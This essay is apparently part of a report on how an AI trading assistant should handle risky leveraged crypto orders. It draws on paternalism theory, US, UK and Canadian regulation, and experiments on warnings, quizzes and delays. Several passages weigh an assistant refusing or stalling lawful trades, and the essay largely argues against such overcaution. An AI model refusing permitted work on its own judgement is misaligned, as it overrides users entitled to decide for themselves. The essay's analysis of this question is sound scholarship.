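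The first premise is often false. If the renter loses the money, the landlord may go unpaid, and a partner or children may lose their home. Mill thought society could justly punish a man whose extravagance left him unable to pay his debts or support his family. The punishment would be for failing in his duty to his creditors or family, not for extravagance, and Mill added that diverting the money into even the most prudent investment would have been just as wrong.

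This objection therefore has little to do with leverage, except that leverage makes the rent more likely to go unpaid. It also applies to much more than trading. If the renter asked an assistant to book a $5,000 holiday, the rent money would certainly be gone, yet few people would expect the assistant to refuse on the landlord's behalf. There is a good reason to treat the two requests differently, which is that a renter who books a holiday knows the money is spent, while one who trades may be counting on getting it back. But that reason depends on the renter's understanding and would apply even if no rent were due.

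The second premise describes a person, but the assistant has to respond to a particular choice. Feinberg pointed out that competent adults sometimes make choices that are not fully voluntary, because they are mistaken about a fact, drunk, very upset or acting under a compulsion. He argued that the more serious and less reversible the likely harm, the more voluntary a choice must be before other people should stand back. On this view, the assistant needn't ask anything before a $100 trade at 2x leverage, but a question or two would be justified before it trades a month's rent at 20x.

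Misunderstanding is the easier problem. If the first user believes a 5% fall in bitcoin would cost them $250, they haven't really chosen the trade the assistant is about to place. Telling them it would cost the whole $5,000 is hardly paternalism, because they still make the decision.

Compulsion is harder to address than ignorance because information alone won't do much for someone with a gambling disorder, who may understand every fact about the trade and still feel unable to stop. Some warning signs could appear in a conversation, such as larger stakes after each loss or borrowing to trade, but plenty of overeager traders do these things without having a disorder. If an assistant treats every reckless order as a sign of compulsion, it will block the same choices as a hard paternalist would, even if its policy is described as soft paternalism.

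### Declining to help and preventing a choice

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if declining to place the order would override the user's choice, and it usually doesn't seem to. If Claude declines the renter's order, the renter can open the broker's app and place it there in about a minute. Similarly, a friend who won't drive you to the casino hasn't stopped you from gambling. Mill also thought people were free to avoid someone whose conduct they disapproved of.

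The motive for a refusal may still matter. Seana Shiffrin's *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) argued that paternalism means substituting one's own judgement for another person's on a matter that is theirs to decide, and that people can do this by withholding help as well as by force. On her account, a court that won't enforce an exploitative contract need not be paternalistic, because it may simply not want to assist in exploitation. A developer could say the same about helping someone gamble away their rent. But if the developer really refuses because it thinks it knows better than the user what is good for them, the refusal is paternalistic, even if the user can easily go elsewhere.

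The comparison with a friend also makes the assistant's refusal seem more justified than it is. A friend who refuses to drive is deciding how to spend their own evening, while an assistant gives up nothing by placing an order. The freedom at stake is the developer's freedom to choose what services it sells, which deserves some respect, but less when customers have few alternatives. The common law has long required innkeepers to accept any traveller they have room for, partly because someone turned away at night may have nowhere else to go.

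Customers may soon have few alternatives among assistants. Claude works with nine of the ten broker products that Chmiel counted, so a policy change by one developer could affect nearly all of them. A customer turned down by one human broker may be accepted by another, but copies of the same model will mostly make the same decision. For now, customers can use the broker's own app. If most trading moved to assistants and brokers neglected their apps, refusals by two or three developers could come close to a ban that no legislature had voted for and customers could not appeal.

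The user's ability to trade elsewhere is an awkward defense of refusing a leveraged trade. A refusal protects the user less when trading elsewhere is easy, and comes closer to preventing the trade when it is hard. The users most likely to benefit from a refusal are those with no strong wish to trade, but they would presumably also drop the order if asked a clear question, which constrains them less.

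An assistant that won't place an order should tell the user immediately and point out that the broker may still accept it. If the hedger sends the order from a phone and learns an hour later that the assistant didn't place it, the hedger has carried the full risk for that hour.

### Conly's case for hard paternalism

Mill opposed compulsion partly because he thought adults know their own interests better than anyone else does. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope calls this the best-judge argument, and he lists the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart among the defenders of hard paternalism. In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), Hart complained that Mill imagined the typical adult as a middle-aged man with settled desires that outside influences could not easily stir up. That description poorly fits a user who has just received a phone alert that bitcoin has jumped 6%.

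Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), takes this line of thought much further. She starts with the fact that people eat too much, borrow too much and save too little. The usual remedies are willpower and urging people to do better, but psychologists have found that people make predictable errors even when they know about them. She concludes that we are "intractably irrational" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Against Autonomy*). On her view, blocking a choice that will defeat a person's own goals helps them get what they want. The review *Against autonomy* (2014) explains that her paternalism therefore covers means and not ends, so the government should help people reach their goals but not choose those goals for them. She would ban cigarettes and limit how much debt people can run up.

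Conly supports a restriction only if it stops people from doing something that really conflicts with their long-term goals. It must also work, do more good than harm, and be the most efficient way of achieving its aim. In a review excerpted in First Things' *Justifying Paternalism*, Cass Sunstein describes Conly's approach as a matter of pragmatic judgements about costs and benefits.

The renter's order probably meets Conly's first condition, if the renter wants to keep their home. A refusal by one assistant does badly on the second, because the order can go through elsewhere. A legal cap on leverage does better, since traders who stayed with their brokers after such caps generally earned better returns. Conly's argument, the best-known recent defence of hard paternalism, therefore supports leverage limits more than refusals by assistants. Conly is also writing about governments, which answer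 to voters, while developers do not.

*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) distinguishes two liberal replies. Some liberals argue that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run. Others hold that it violates a right to autonomy whatever its results. *Against Paternalism*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, makes the second reply to Conly, arguing that respecting people means taking their rights seriously as well as caring about their welfare. On this view, the renter's regret next month would not show that someone should have stopped them.

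The argument about long-run harm has some support from the investment industry, where firms can use protective rules for their own purposes. Chapman and Cutler, a law firm, argues that some brokers keep certain funds with built-in loss protection off their platforms because regulators call them complex, while recommending similar and more expensive products from their own affiliates. A broker's AI assistant could likewise turn down trades because they earn the broker little, while claiming to protect the customer.

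### Nudges and their critics

In 2003, the economist Richard Thaler and Sunstein proposed a milder approach, which they called libertarian paternalism. In *Nudge* (2008), they defined a nudge as a feature of how choices are presented that predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or significantly changing the financial incentives. Enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out is the standard example. Thaler and Sunstein argue that some nudging is unavoidable because every form needs a default.

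That argument works well when the user hasn't chosen the leverage and the product needs a default, since 2x is safer than 20x. It works less well for the example order, where the user has already chosen 20x. The assistant could still show what the same $5,000 would do at 5x and let the user pick, but it doesn't have to add that nudge.

Conly objects that nudges are too weak, while other critics object to how they work. In *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued that shaping people's choices by exploiting flaws in their reasoning reduces their control over their own decisions, even when every option stays open, and that giving people reasons does not.

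An assistant could easily go from informing users to manipulating them, because it knows a lot about them and writes persuasively. Telling a renter "A 5% fall would cost you the rent" gives them a reason to reconsider the trade. A vivid description of their children being evicted might work better, but mainly by frightening them. One rough test is whether the message would still work if the user knew why the assistant had worded it that way.

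### Entertainment and the chance of a large gain

Some people enjoy leveraged trading even when they lose money. If the first user is wealthy and enjoys following the price, the $5,000 may buy as much pleasure as a weekend away. The fact that most such traders lose money is then no more an objection to the trade than the price of a weekend away is an objection to going. This defence works only if the user can afford the loss.

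A different defence of leveraged trading applies to people who can't afford to lose the money. They may reasonably accept poor odds for a gain that would lift them into a different position in life. For someone with no other savings, a safe return of 5% a year would turn $5,000 into $5,250, which changes very little, but $10,000 might clear a debt or put down a deposit. A renter who has $5,000 and needs $10,000 by the end of the month is certain to fall short with a safe investment. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage made a similar point in *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948) to explain why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

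Conly's focus on means is hard to apply here, because the assistant can't tell whether the order defeats the renter's goals without knowing what they are. The renter may care most about keeping the flat, or may already expect to lose it unless the money doubles. But the loss could change the renter's life as much as the gain would, and eviction is very hard to reverse.

Even a renter set on doubling the money has a reason to reconsider 20x. At 5x, the exposure is $25,000, so doubling the $5,000 takes a 20% rise. If the exchange still requires a maintenance margin of about 3.33% of the exposure, liquidation starts after a fall of roughly 16.7%. On the earlier assumptions of no drift and no costs, the chance of doubling the money before liquidation starts is

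16.7 / (16.7 + 20) ≈ 45%

compared with 25% at 20x. The 5x position leaves less if it goes wrong (about $833 when liquidation starts, against $3,333), so both are fair bets. It also takes much longer. With daily volatility of 3%, bitcoin would need about 37 days on average to reach one of the two levels, compared with about one day at 20x, and 37 days may be too long for someone with rent due next month.

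An assistant that explains this is helping the renter pursue the renter's own aim. It doesn't have to decide whether the aim is wise.

### The SEC's plan to screen customers

Any check based on how badly a loss would hurt someone will stop poorer people more often than rich ones. It would block the example order from the renter but allow it from a millionaire. US regulators faced this and several other objections when they considered screening customers who make their own investment decisions.

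The SEC's attempt concerned leveraged and inverse funds, which aim to return a multiple or the opposite of an index's daily movement. These funds reset every day, so volatile markets erode their value, as they do with any position held at constant leverage. This erosion can surprise people who keep the funds for months.

In November 2019, the SEC proposed that brokers and advisers approve each retail customer before letting them trade leveraged funds, even if no one had recommended the trade. Firms would have had to ask about the customer's income, liquid wealth, objectives and experience, and what share of their liquid wealth they planned to invest. The SEC modeled the proposal on the existing approval process for options. All five commissioners backed it, according to Commissioner Lee (2020).

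Most commenters opposed the screening rules outright, according to the SEC's October 2020 final rule, *Use of Derivatives by Registered Investment Companies and Business Development Companies*. Many were individuals who wrote that they understood the risks and feared that a broker might not approve them. The fund company ProShares called the rules "unprecedented, unnecessary and harmful restrictions on investor choice". One investor, Kanter (2020), used the funds to hedge a portfolio because options cost more, and wrote that restrictions "would hurt the small investors the most".

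Commenters also warned that the cost of screening and the risk of being sued over it might lead brokers to stop offering the funds to retail customers. Similarly, an AI developer liable for judging each leveraged trade might find it cheaper to switch off leveraged trading for all users, including those who use it to hedge.

Some commenters, however, supported the rules, and several wrote that many retail investors did not understand the funds. After markets became volatile in early 2020, the SEC's investor education office heard from people whose funds had not behaved as they expected, some of whom had lost a lot of money. These may well have been different people from those who defended the funds in comments, because investors write in to defend a product when they feel sure of it, and those who have misunderstood it don't find out until they lose money.

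The SEC gave mainly legal and practical reasons for dropping the screening rules. The law behind the proposal limits borrowing by funds, and the SEC accepted that imposing duties on brokers and advisers, whom that law doesn't cover, was an awkward way to serve it. Many leveraged funds could also meet the final rule's general limit on risk, so investors would keep a meaningful choice. Existing duties already covered many of the same concerns when a broker or adviser recommended a fund. The SEC asked its staff to study whether people who traded on their own needed more protection.

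The SEC limited the funds' leverage instead of requiring a check on the customer. New funds generally cannot aim for more than twice an index's return, but about 70 existing funds above that level could continue under certain conditions. Lee objected that the final rule abandoned much of what had made the proposal balanced. Another commissioner, Crenshaw (2020), argued that existing safeguards would do "virtually nothing" for the many people who buy these funds through self-directed accounts.

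### FINRA's Notice 22-08

FINRA returned to the subject in March 2022 with *Regulatory Notice 22-08*, which proposed no rule but requested comments on many possible measures for options and "complex products". FINRA asked whether customers should have to pass a knowledge check, or take a course if they failed, and whether they should have to wait before answering a questionnaire a second time. It also asked brokers whether they had tried restricting these products to wealthy customers and, if so, whether it had worked.

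Financial Planning's *FINRA’s potential regulation of ‘complex products’ meets serious blowback from investors* reported more than 800 opposing comments at an early stage, and the list of comments on FINRA's website eventually reached 16,819. One of the comments posted by FINRA (2022) called wealth requirements "classist and discriminatory". Robinhood warned of a return to a time when only "elite and privileged investors" could use options, according to InvestmentNews' *Financial industry worries about Finra’s next step on complex products*. Ric Edelman, who represents financial professionals interested in digital assets, compared an investor exam to making patients pass a test on health care before taking a pill.

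Edelman's comparison to prescription drugs helps his side less than it seems to. Patients don't take a test before they take a drug, but they do need a prescription, which is a much stricter control. Edelman himself suggested that investors should rely on professional advisers.

In its *Letter in Response to FINRA Request for Comment on Complex Products* (2022), Americans for Financial Reform joined two other consumer groups, the Consumer Federation of America and Better Markets, in asking for protections beyond disclosure.

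The number of comments is poor evidence of what investors in general think. Fund companies asked their customers to write in, as Direxion did in *FINRA Proposes Limiting Access to Leveraged and Inverse ETFs* (2022), a title that overstates what FINRA had done. The text posted as *Won Jang Comment On Regulatory Notice 22-08* still contains a campaign's advice to express views "in your own words". Most people who sign a form letter already use the products and want to keep them, though they may sincerely agree with all of it.

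In May 2022, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, said "our minds are not made up" about rules for complex products, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Minds Are Not Made Up on Complex Product Regs* (2022). More than two years later, the law firm Chapman and Cutler still described a 2012 notice as the governing text for determining which products count as complex.

The objections were mostly to exams, wealth limits and other barriers that would keep customers from a whole category of products. An assistant that asks one question about one order would impose much less on the user. It could also avoid a wealth limit by asking whether the user can afford to lose this money, since many people of modest means could truthfully say yes. But the complaint about class would still partly apply, because nearly everyone who has to say no will be poor.

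### The first three users

For the first user, soft paternalism is enough. The stakes are high and the assistant doesn't know whether the user understands 20x leverage, but it could probably find out by asking one question. If the user understands and still wants the trade, the case for placing it is strong.

Delay can cost the hedger money, so the assistant should place the order at once if it already knows about the short position. If it doesn't, it can't tell the hedger from the first user, and the best it can do is ask a question an experienced trader can answer in a few seconds.

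The renter is the hardest of the three cases for a defender of autonomy. Once the renter knows that a 5% fall would wipe out the rent money, only hard paternalism or the interests of other people could justify a refusal. Hard paternalism is a weak justification for a refusal that the renter can get around in a minute. Protecting the renter's children, if there are any, is a better reason, and it wouldn't be paternalistic towards the renter. But an assistant that refused for that reason would have to be ready to refuse the holiday too. If the renter lives alone and has understood the warning, the argument from autonomy favours placing the order.

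### The user who asked to be stopped

Respect for autonomy alone can't settle the fourth user's case, because last month's request not to trade after losses and this week's order are both the user's own wishes.

Dworkin discussed the classic case of this kind. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Dworkin thought the crew were entitled to ignore his pleas even if he claimed to have changed his mind, because that was what he had wanted to guard against. He also argued that rational people, knowing their own weaknesses, would agree in advance to some limited paternalism as a kind of insurance. Of the four users, only the fourth actually made such an agreement, and for the others it is hypothetical.

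Nir Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes between a person's current judgement being mistaken by a standard that belongs to their own outlook, which may include their "true" or "ideal" self, and its being mistaken only by someone else's standard. An assistant that refuses the renter because gambling with rent is imprudent may be applying an outside standard, whereas one that holds the fourth user to last month's request is applying that user's own standard.

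Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that appeals to a person's true self let others claim to know what the person "really" wants and ignore what the person says they want. The danger is smaller here because the assistant has the instruction in the user's own words and doesn't have to guess at a hidden self.

Still, an earlier request shouldn't override a later one just because it came first. The user may have learned something since, or may have made the request in a bad mood and forgotten about it. It's also unclear whether "losing money" means this week or overall, and whether the user meant to include trades that reduce risk. Odysseus's instructions were much clearer, since he told his crew what he would say and how to respond.

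The timing of the new order is a reason to follow the earlier request. The user placed the order straight after a loss, which is the situation they had foreseen, and nothing suggests that they have reconsidered the rule itself. If they had asked to cancel the rule during a quiet week, the assistant would have had no good reason to object. Gambling self-exclusion schemes make use of this difference. GAMSTOP, which lets people in Britain bar themselves from online gambling sites, keeps the bar in place for at least six months and doesn't let them cancel early.

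An assistant could follow a gentler version of the same rule by declining the trade for now, quoting the user's month-old instruction back to them, and letting them cancel it, effective, say, the next day. The instruction would then be binding for long enough to serve its purpose, but not permanently. Mill's view of slavery contracts gives a reason for the time limit, since he denied that a person could use their freedom to sign all of it away.

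The assistant could have avoided much of the difficulty by asking, when the user first made the request, what counts as losing, how long the rule should last and how the user wanted to be able to cancel it. It should also have told the user if it might not remember the request in a later conversation, because a user who believes the assistant will stop them may not set a limit with the broker, and would then be worse off than if the assistant had never agreed.

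## Informed consent: warnings, tests, delays and refusals

If users are allowed to make a risky trade once they understand it, an assistant needs a way to tell whether they do. The idea of informed consent comes mainly from medicine. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished two meanings of the term. In the first, a person authorises something with substantial understanding and free from other people's control. In the second, a person does whatever an institution's rules count as consent, such as signing a form. A user who ticks the box on a broker's risk warning has consented in the second sense, but perhaps not in the first.

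### What the user has to understand

Someone who consents to the example order should understand its exposure, liquidation price, costs and likelihood of loss. If bitcoin trades at $100,000 and the exchange uses Coinbase's ratio of maintenance to initial margin, the exchange starts closing the $100,000 position when bitcoin falls to about $98,300. On the earlier assumptions about fees and volatility, a fall large enough to wipe out the stake is slightly more likely than not within a week. Opening and closing the position costs about $100, and holding it can cost another $30 a day.

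Ticking "I understand that leveraged products carry a high risk of loss" is little evidence that a user understands the risk of a particular order, because the statement is equally true at 2x and 20x leverage.

Consent is harder to interpret when the user gave it weeks earlier. Mills distinguishes an "approver", who authorises each action an AI system prepares, from an "observer", who watches it act within agreed limits. An approver can see the liquidation price before agreeing, but a user who once told an assistant to use leverage "when it looks worthwhile" could not, because the trade did not exist yet. The market may also have become more volatile since then. If bitcoin's daily volatility has risen from 3% to 6%, the chance of a 5% fall within a day has gone from about 10% to about 40%.

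A user can meaningfully consent in advance to a set of limits, such as leverage of at most 3x, a total loss of at most $500 and an expiry date. Some regulators already treat customers' old declarations as out of date. UK firms selling ordinary crypto must ask customers about their wealth or experience again after 12 months to keep making them direct offers, according to the FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024).

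### Seven possible responses

An assistant could respond to the example order in at least seven ways, listed here from roughly the least to the most intrusive:

1. Place the order without comment.
2. State the liquidation price and the maximum loss.
3. Ask one question, such as whether the user can afford to lose the money.
4. Test whether the user understands the product.
5. Make the user wait.
6. Propose a smaller position.
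7. Refuse.

The relative severity of warnings, tests, delays and refusals varies by user. For a hedger, a day's delay could be worse than an immediate refusal, which at least lets them place the trade elsewhere. The evidence on these measures comes from trading apps and online experiments, and most participants were not risking their own money.

### Placing the order without comment

An assistant that says nothing about risk can still influence how much people trade. In *Digital engagement practices* (2024), Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues had 9,140 people trade on a mock app for five minutes with a real stake worth £0.50. Each trade after the first allocation cost 2%, and prices moved unpredictably around the same growth rate, so the best strategy was to invest once and stop. Pop-up notifications about price moves raised the number of trades by 11%, and points towards a prize draw by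 12%. Both also increased the share of trades in the riskiest assets, but final portfolios were no riskier.

The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) found a larger effect in a 2022 experiment in which 2,430 people traded with play money. Those who received nearly worthless points for trading made 39% more trades. In a later OSC experiment, people who could copy a "high performing" user traded 18% more in the promoted stocks.

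Data from real accounts are consistent with this, but harder to interpret. According to Burness Paull's *Expanding consumer access to investments*, the FCA found significantly worse returns among users of apps with many such features. Almost all of the difference came from crypto and CFDs, which only those apps offered. People also choose apps that suit them. In a randomised experiment, *Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior* attributed 70% of the difference in trading between game-like and plain platforms to who chose each platform, and 30% to the features.

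Notifications are the most relevant feature for assistants. Gathergood and colleagues cite a study of a large broker's records in which notifications led people to trade with more leverage. An assistant that tells the user bitcoin has jumped 6% and offers to place a trade combines a notification with an order form, so it is hardly neutral if it doesn't mention the risk.

### Stating what the user could lose

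CFD firms in the EU and UK must tell customers what percentage of their retail accounts lose money. There is little evidence that these warnings change how people trade. Europe introduced them in August 2018 together with its leverage caps, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. In *The Effect of Risk Warning Content for Contract for Difference Products*, Mullett, Smart and Stewart (2018) tested new warnings by showing UK internet users a web page for a fictional CFD. The warnings improved two of three measures of understanding, but the study didn't measure trading. Weiss-Cohen, Torrance and Newall audited the 14 most popular CFD apps in the UK and found that 31.6% of the risk warnings fell short of the regulator's standards.

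Clearer wording helps people understand risk. In *Pausing, reading, and reflecting* (Farghly, Hayes and colleagues, 2022), 4,008 people went through a fictional crowdfunding investment. Short questions and answers about the main risks made participants 8 percentage points more likely to answer a comprehension question correctly, and a version with a personalised pop-up raised this to 14 points. The amount participants would recommend that a friend invest fell by 13% to 26%. These were stated intentions about someone else's money, so they are weak evidence of what investors would do with their own.

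The best evidence on behaviour comes from CIRO's *Enabling DIY investors to make more informed, deliberate decisions* (2026). CIRO, which regulates Canadian investment dealers, worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, to recruit 2,991 people. Participants imagined having $10,000 to invest for the medium to long term and decided whether to open margin, options and crypto accounts. Everyone saw a standard disclosure, and three of the four groups then saw either a short quiz, a box to tick or a warning that stated possible losses in dollars.

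| Share opening each account | Margin | Options | Crypto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard disclosure only | 49% | 57% | 60% |
| Losses in dollars | 41% | 46% | 56% |
| Tick box | 52% | 57% | 62% |
| Quiz | 46% | 40% | 55% |

The dollar warning and the quiz each cut the number of accounts opened by 16%, and the money people then put into these products fell by 10% to 11%. The tick box had no significant effect on either.

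General knowledge of the risks did not explain these results. People who ticked the box answered more questions about risk correctly than the control group but opened just as many accounts. Those who saw losses in dollars learned no more than the control group but opened fewer accounts. CIRO didn't test whether they understood the dollar figures, so the dollar warning may have worked by informing people, by frightening them or both.

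The dollar warning is encouraging for assistants because it closely resembles stating the liquidation price and maximum loss. But its effect was smallest for crypto, the most familiar of the three products, and 95% of participants had conservative to moderate risk preferences. CIRO saw no effect among "aggressive" investors, though there were too few of them to be sure. People who ask for 20x leverage unprompted probably have more in common with that group.

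### Questions and tests

Questions can make people think, but people can also click through them without thinking. In Farghly and colleagues' experiment, having to type how much money they were prepared to lose didn't improve people's understanding beyond what the short explanation had achieved, and neither did tick boxes. People who saw tick boxes were also less likely to open further information about the risks than people who saw only the explanation, perhaps because they were used to ticking boxes and moving on.

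CIRO's quiz had its largest effect on options, where it reduced account opening by 29%. People got the options questions wrong most often, and CIRO thinks their mistakes made them reconsider. However, 30% of the quiz group left the study early, compared with 19.5% of the control group. If people who would have opened accounts were the most likely to leave, the quiz would appear to change more minds than it did. Only 21% of the group shown the dollar warning left early, so that result is more reliable.

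Real tests often give people little reason to reconsider. When the FCA reviewed UK crypto firms, it found tests in which "all of the above" was correct whenever it appeared, and one in which the right answer was always much longer than the others. The FCA's rules require firms to turn away customers who fail, but those customers can try again. After two failures in a row, the firm must make them wait at least 24 hours, and some firms allowed unlimited attempts. The review covered firms' practices, so it doesn't show how many people gave up after failing or how those who eventually passed traded.

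Germany has adopted a stricter test for turbo certificates, which ESMA (2025) describes as leveraged debt securities that expire at once if the price reaches a set threshold. Since June 16, 2026, buyers have had to pass the test and repeat it every six months, according to FX News Group's *Germany introduces new rules for turbo certificates offering to retail investors*. They must answer every prescribed question correctly, but the regulator sets no limit on failed attempts, according to PayTechLaw's *Turbo Certificates on a Leash*. A buyer can therefore pass by retrying until they learn which answers the bank accepts.

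People also misreport their circumstances when access depends on their answers. *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* (Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2022) describes an FCA experiment in which 8,094 people could declare themselves wealthy or experienced enough for restricted investments. In the control group, over half did so, although a separate survey suggested that only about 16% qualified. Making people tick the specific criteria they met and write a short supporting statement reduced that share, but it stayed well above 16%.

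### Making the user wait

The UK requires crypto firms to wait at least 24 hours before showing a first-time customer a direct offer to invest. When the FCA announced the rule, Sheldon Mills, then an executive director there, said that "research shows many regret making a hasty decision", according to Blockworks' *UK Regulator’s New Crypto Rules Include ‘Cooling-off Period’ for Investors*. In an FCA survey reported by The Independent, 40% said they had regretted investing in hyped products, but such regret doesn't show that waiting a day would have changed their minds.

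The FCA found that every firm in its review had introduced the wait, but did not report how many customers left during it. In the self-certification experiment, adding a time delay did not reduce the number of people who declared themselves eligible. The roughly 25 investors in CIRO's focus groups disliked forced pauses of around 30 seconds, and some felt a countdown might encourage them to go ahead. Neither result is much evidence about the effect of a full day's wait, which gives people time to sleep on the decision or talk to someone.

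A day's wait before every leveraged order could also leave the order out of date. With a daily volatility of 3%, bitcoin often moves further in a day than the 1.67% fall that starts liquidation. After the wait, the user would need a new liquidation price and might no longer have a reason to trade. The UK rule mostly avoids this problem because the wait applies only once, when someone is new to the firm.

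### Smaller positions and refusals

The main evidence that smaller positions help traders comes from leverage caps. Traders who stayed with their brokers after the caps took effect generally earned better returns. But a cap prevents traders from taking larger positions, while an assistant can only suggest smaller ones. Less confident investors in CIRO's focus groups said warnings might lead them to invest less in a trade, but CIRO didn't observe whether they did.

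Suggesting "try 2x instead" may also count as a recommendation, while showing the possible loss at 2x, 5x and 20x and letting the user choose is closer to giving information. In March 2026, CIRO (2026) gave Canadian execution-only brokers more freedom to offer aids of this kind. According to its research report, they are generally permitted if they do not amount to a recommendation.

Refusal has the least direct evidence behind it. None of these experiments tracked whether people turned away by a firm gave up, borrowed someone else's account or found a riskier exchange, so the case for refusing depends on guesses about what users do next.

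### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose 1,000 users ask for a leveraged trade and the assistant asks each of them one question. On reflection, 100 withdraw, and each avoids an expected loss of $1,000. The question costs each of the other 900 users $5 in time and annoyance. Asking saves $100,000 and costs $4,500, a net benefit of $95,500.

More generally, if a share *p* of users would withdraw, each avoiding a loss *L*, and the question costs everyone else *c*, asking is worthwhile when

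p × L > (1 − p) × c

which means that *p* must be greater than c / (L + c). With these numbers the threshold is 5 / 1,005, or about 0.5%, so five withdrawals in 1,000 are enough. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Users who withdraw | Loss avoided | Cost to the others | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 100 | $100,000 | $4,500 | $95,500 |
| Hardly anyone would withdraw | 1 | $1,000 | $4,995 | −$3,995 |
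| Fast market, asking costs $150 | 100 | $100,000 | $135,000 | −$35,000 |
| 80% click through without reading | 20 | $20,000 | $4,900 | $15,100 |
| Same question on 20 orders, only the first has any effect | 100 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Each withdrawal avoids only $130 | 100 | $13,000 | $4,500 | $8,500 |

The fast-market case applies mainly to people like the hedger. If bitcoin has no tendency to rise or fall, a minute's delay is as likely to improve the price as to worsen it, so it costs a speculator close to nothing on average. But the hedger bears extra risk during that minute. At a daily volatility of 3%, a typical one-minute move changes the value of a $100,000 position by about $79, and at 10% by about $264.

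The last row matters because $1,000 is a generous figure for a single order. The example order is a fair bet before costs, so the average loss on a position held for one day is only about $130, from fees and funding. The $1,000 figure makes sense if it includes later trades the user would also have given up, or the consequences of missing the rent. Asking is usually not worthwhile for small trades. Opening and closing a 2x position on a $100 stake costs about 20 cents, so a question that costs $5 would almost never be worth it.

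The number of users who would withdraw is unknown. CIRO's dollar warning reduced account opening by 7% for crypto and 19% for options, which would be 70 to 190 users in 1,000. Someone who has already typed an exact order is presumably more committed than someone a researcher asks about opening an account, so the estimate of 100 in 1,000 may be too high. The calculation also treats every withdrawal as a considered decision, but some users may have lost patience.

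### What the assistant would tell each user

These results favour a middle course in which the assistant states the main facts of any highly leveraged order, asks at most one question when the answer could matter, and places the order if an informed user still wants it. It makes an exception if the user has set a rule for themselves. The replies below assume that bitcoin trades at $100,000, that the broker may legally offer the trade, and that the broker's margin ratio matches Coinbase's.

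The assistant knows nothing about the first user, so its question should also let a hedger answer quickly:

> "This opens a $100,000 position. If bitcoin falls about 1.7%, to $98,300, the exchange starts closing it, and a 5% fall could cost you most or all of the $5,000. The chance of that within a week is roughly even. Is this a hedge, or money you can afford to lose?"

Either answer is enough for the assistant to place the order. If the user says they thought a 5% fall would cost $250, the assistant should explain the difference and ask again.

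The renter's reply should mention the rent and give the cost of a smaller position:

> "You told me this $5,000 is next month's rent. At 20x, a 5% fall in bitcoin could take most or all of it, and there's roughly an even chance of that within a week. At 2x, the same fall would cost about $500. Do you want 20x, something smaller, or no trade?"

If the renter chooses 20x leverage, the assistant places the order without asking again. A second warning would add no information and would only pressure someone who has already decided.

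If the assistant already knows about the hedger's short position, it places the order first and reports afterwards:

> "I've opened a $100,000 long at 20x against your $400,000 short. Liquidation starts near $98,300. If the exchange closes the long, you'll again be exposed to the full $400,000 short."

The last sentence is useful even to an expert, because a quick fall followed by a rebound could remove the hedge just before the hedger needs it.

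The fourth user has set a rule, so the assistant follows it for now:

> "Last month you asked me not to let you trade if you'd been losing money. You're down this week, so I haven't placed this order. If you cancel that rule now, it will end at this time tomorrow."

Unless the user asks, the assistant can leave out the usual reminder that the broker's own app may still accept the order, because this user wanted an obstacle and the reminder would weaken it.

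### Annoyed experts and learned answers

Experienced users have good reason to dislike interruptions. In CIRO's focus groups, confident investors wanted speed, and people found very direct language patronising. CIRO suggests letting users reduce or switch off most prompts after seeing them once, but keeping the essential ones for major decisions such as a first high-risk trade. An assistant could remember that a user trades futures for a living and stop asking, then ask again if the stake becomes much larger or the user mentions losing a job. The calculation supports asking once, which produced a net benefit of $95,500, compared with $10,000 for asking on every order.

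The other objection is that users will learn which answer gets the trade executed. If the assistant refuses whenever someone answers no to "Can you afford to lose this?", people will soon say yes, as many did in the self-certification experiment. Some renters would also stop mentioning their rent, so the assistant would know less when they asked for help with a budget.

Under the middle course, users have little reason to lie, because an honest no leads to a clearer warning and they can still make the trade. But the middle course won't stop a determined user, including one with a gambling problem who understands every figure. To stop that user, an assistant would have to check answers against bank records or other evidence, which would be far more intrusive than asking a question.

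## Risk tolerance, capacity for loss and acting for someone else

"Can you afford to lose this money?" is a question about capacity for loss, which is how much a person can lose without serious harm to their life. Risk tolerance is how much risk the person is willing to take. The renter who orders a 20x bitcoin position is willing to risk $5,000 but can't afford to lose it. A retired millionaire who keeps everything in savings accounts could easily absorb a $5,000 loss but doesn't want to risk one.

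Risk tolerance is an attitude, so the user is the main authority on it. Capacity for loss depends mostly on facts that someone else could check, such as savings, income and the bills due this month. If a renter says "I'm comfortable with risk", an assistant has no reason to doubt it, but that doesn't show how the renter would pay the rent after a loss.

Advisers have to consider both. EU suitability rules list the ability to bear losses separately from risk tolerance, and UK guidance from 2011 told firms to ask whether a loss would materially damage the customer's standard of living. A high tolerance doesn't make up for a low capacity, so an adviser who knew about the rent could not recommend the trade just because the renter was keen.

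### How brokers measure tolerance and capacity

Brokers estimate capacity from a customer's income, savings, debts, dependents and when they will need the money. One simple measure is how long the customer could live on what remained after the worst plausible loss. Someone with $20,000 in cash and essential costs of $4,000 a month could live on that cash for five months, and losing $5,000 would reduce this to just under four. The renter would have nothing left to live on. Capacity can also disappear in a day if the customer loses their job.

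Firms measure risk tolerance by asking customers how they would react to a fall in the market, or which of several portfolios they would choose. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reproduces a comparison by the broker Charles Schwab. In its hypothetical figures for 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a worst loss of 14%, and to $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a worst loss of 44%.

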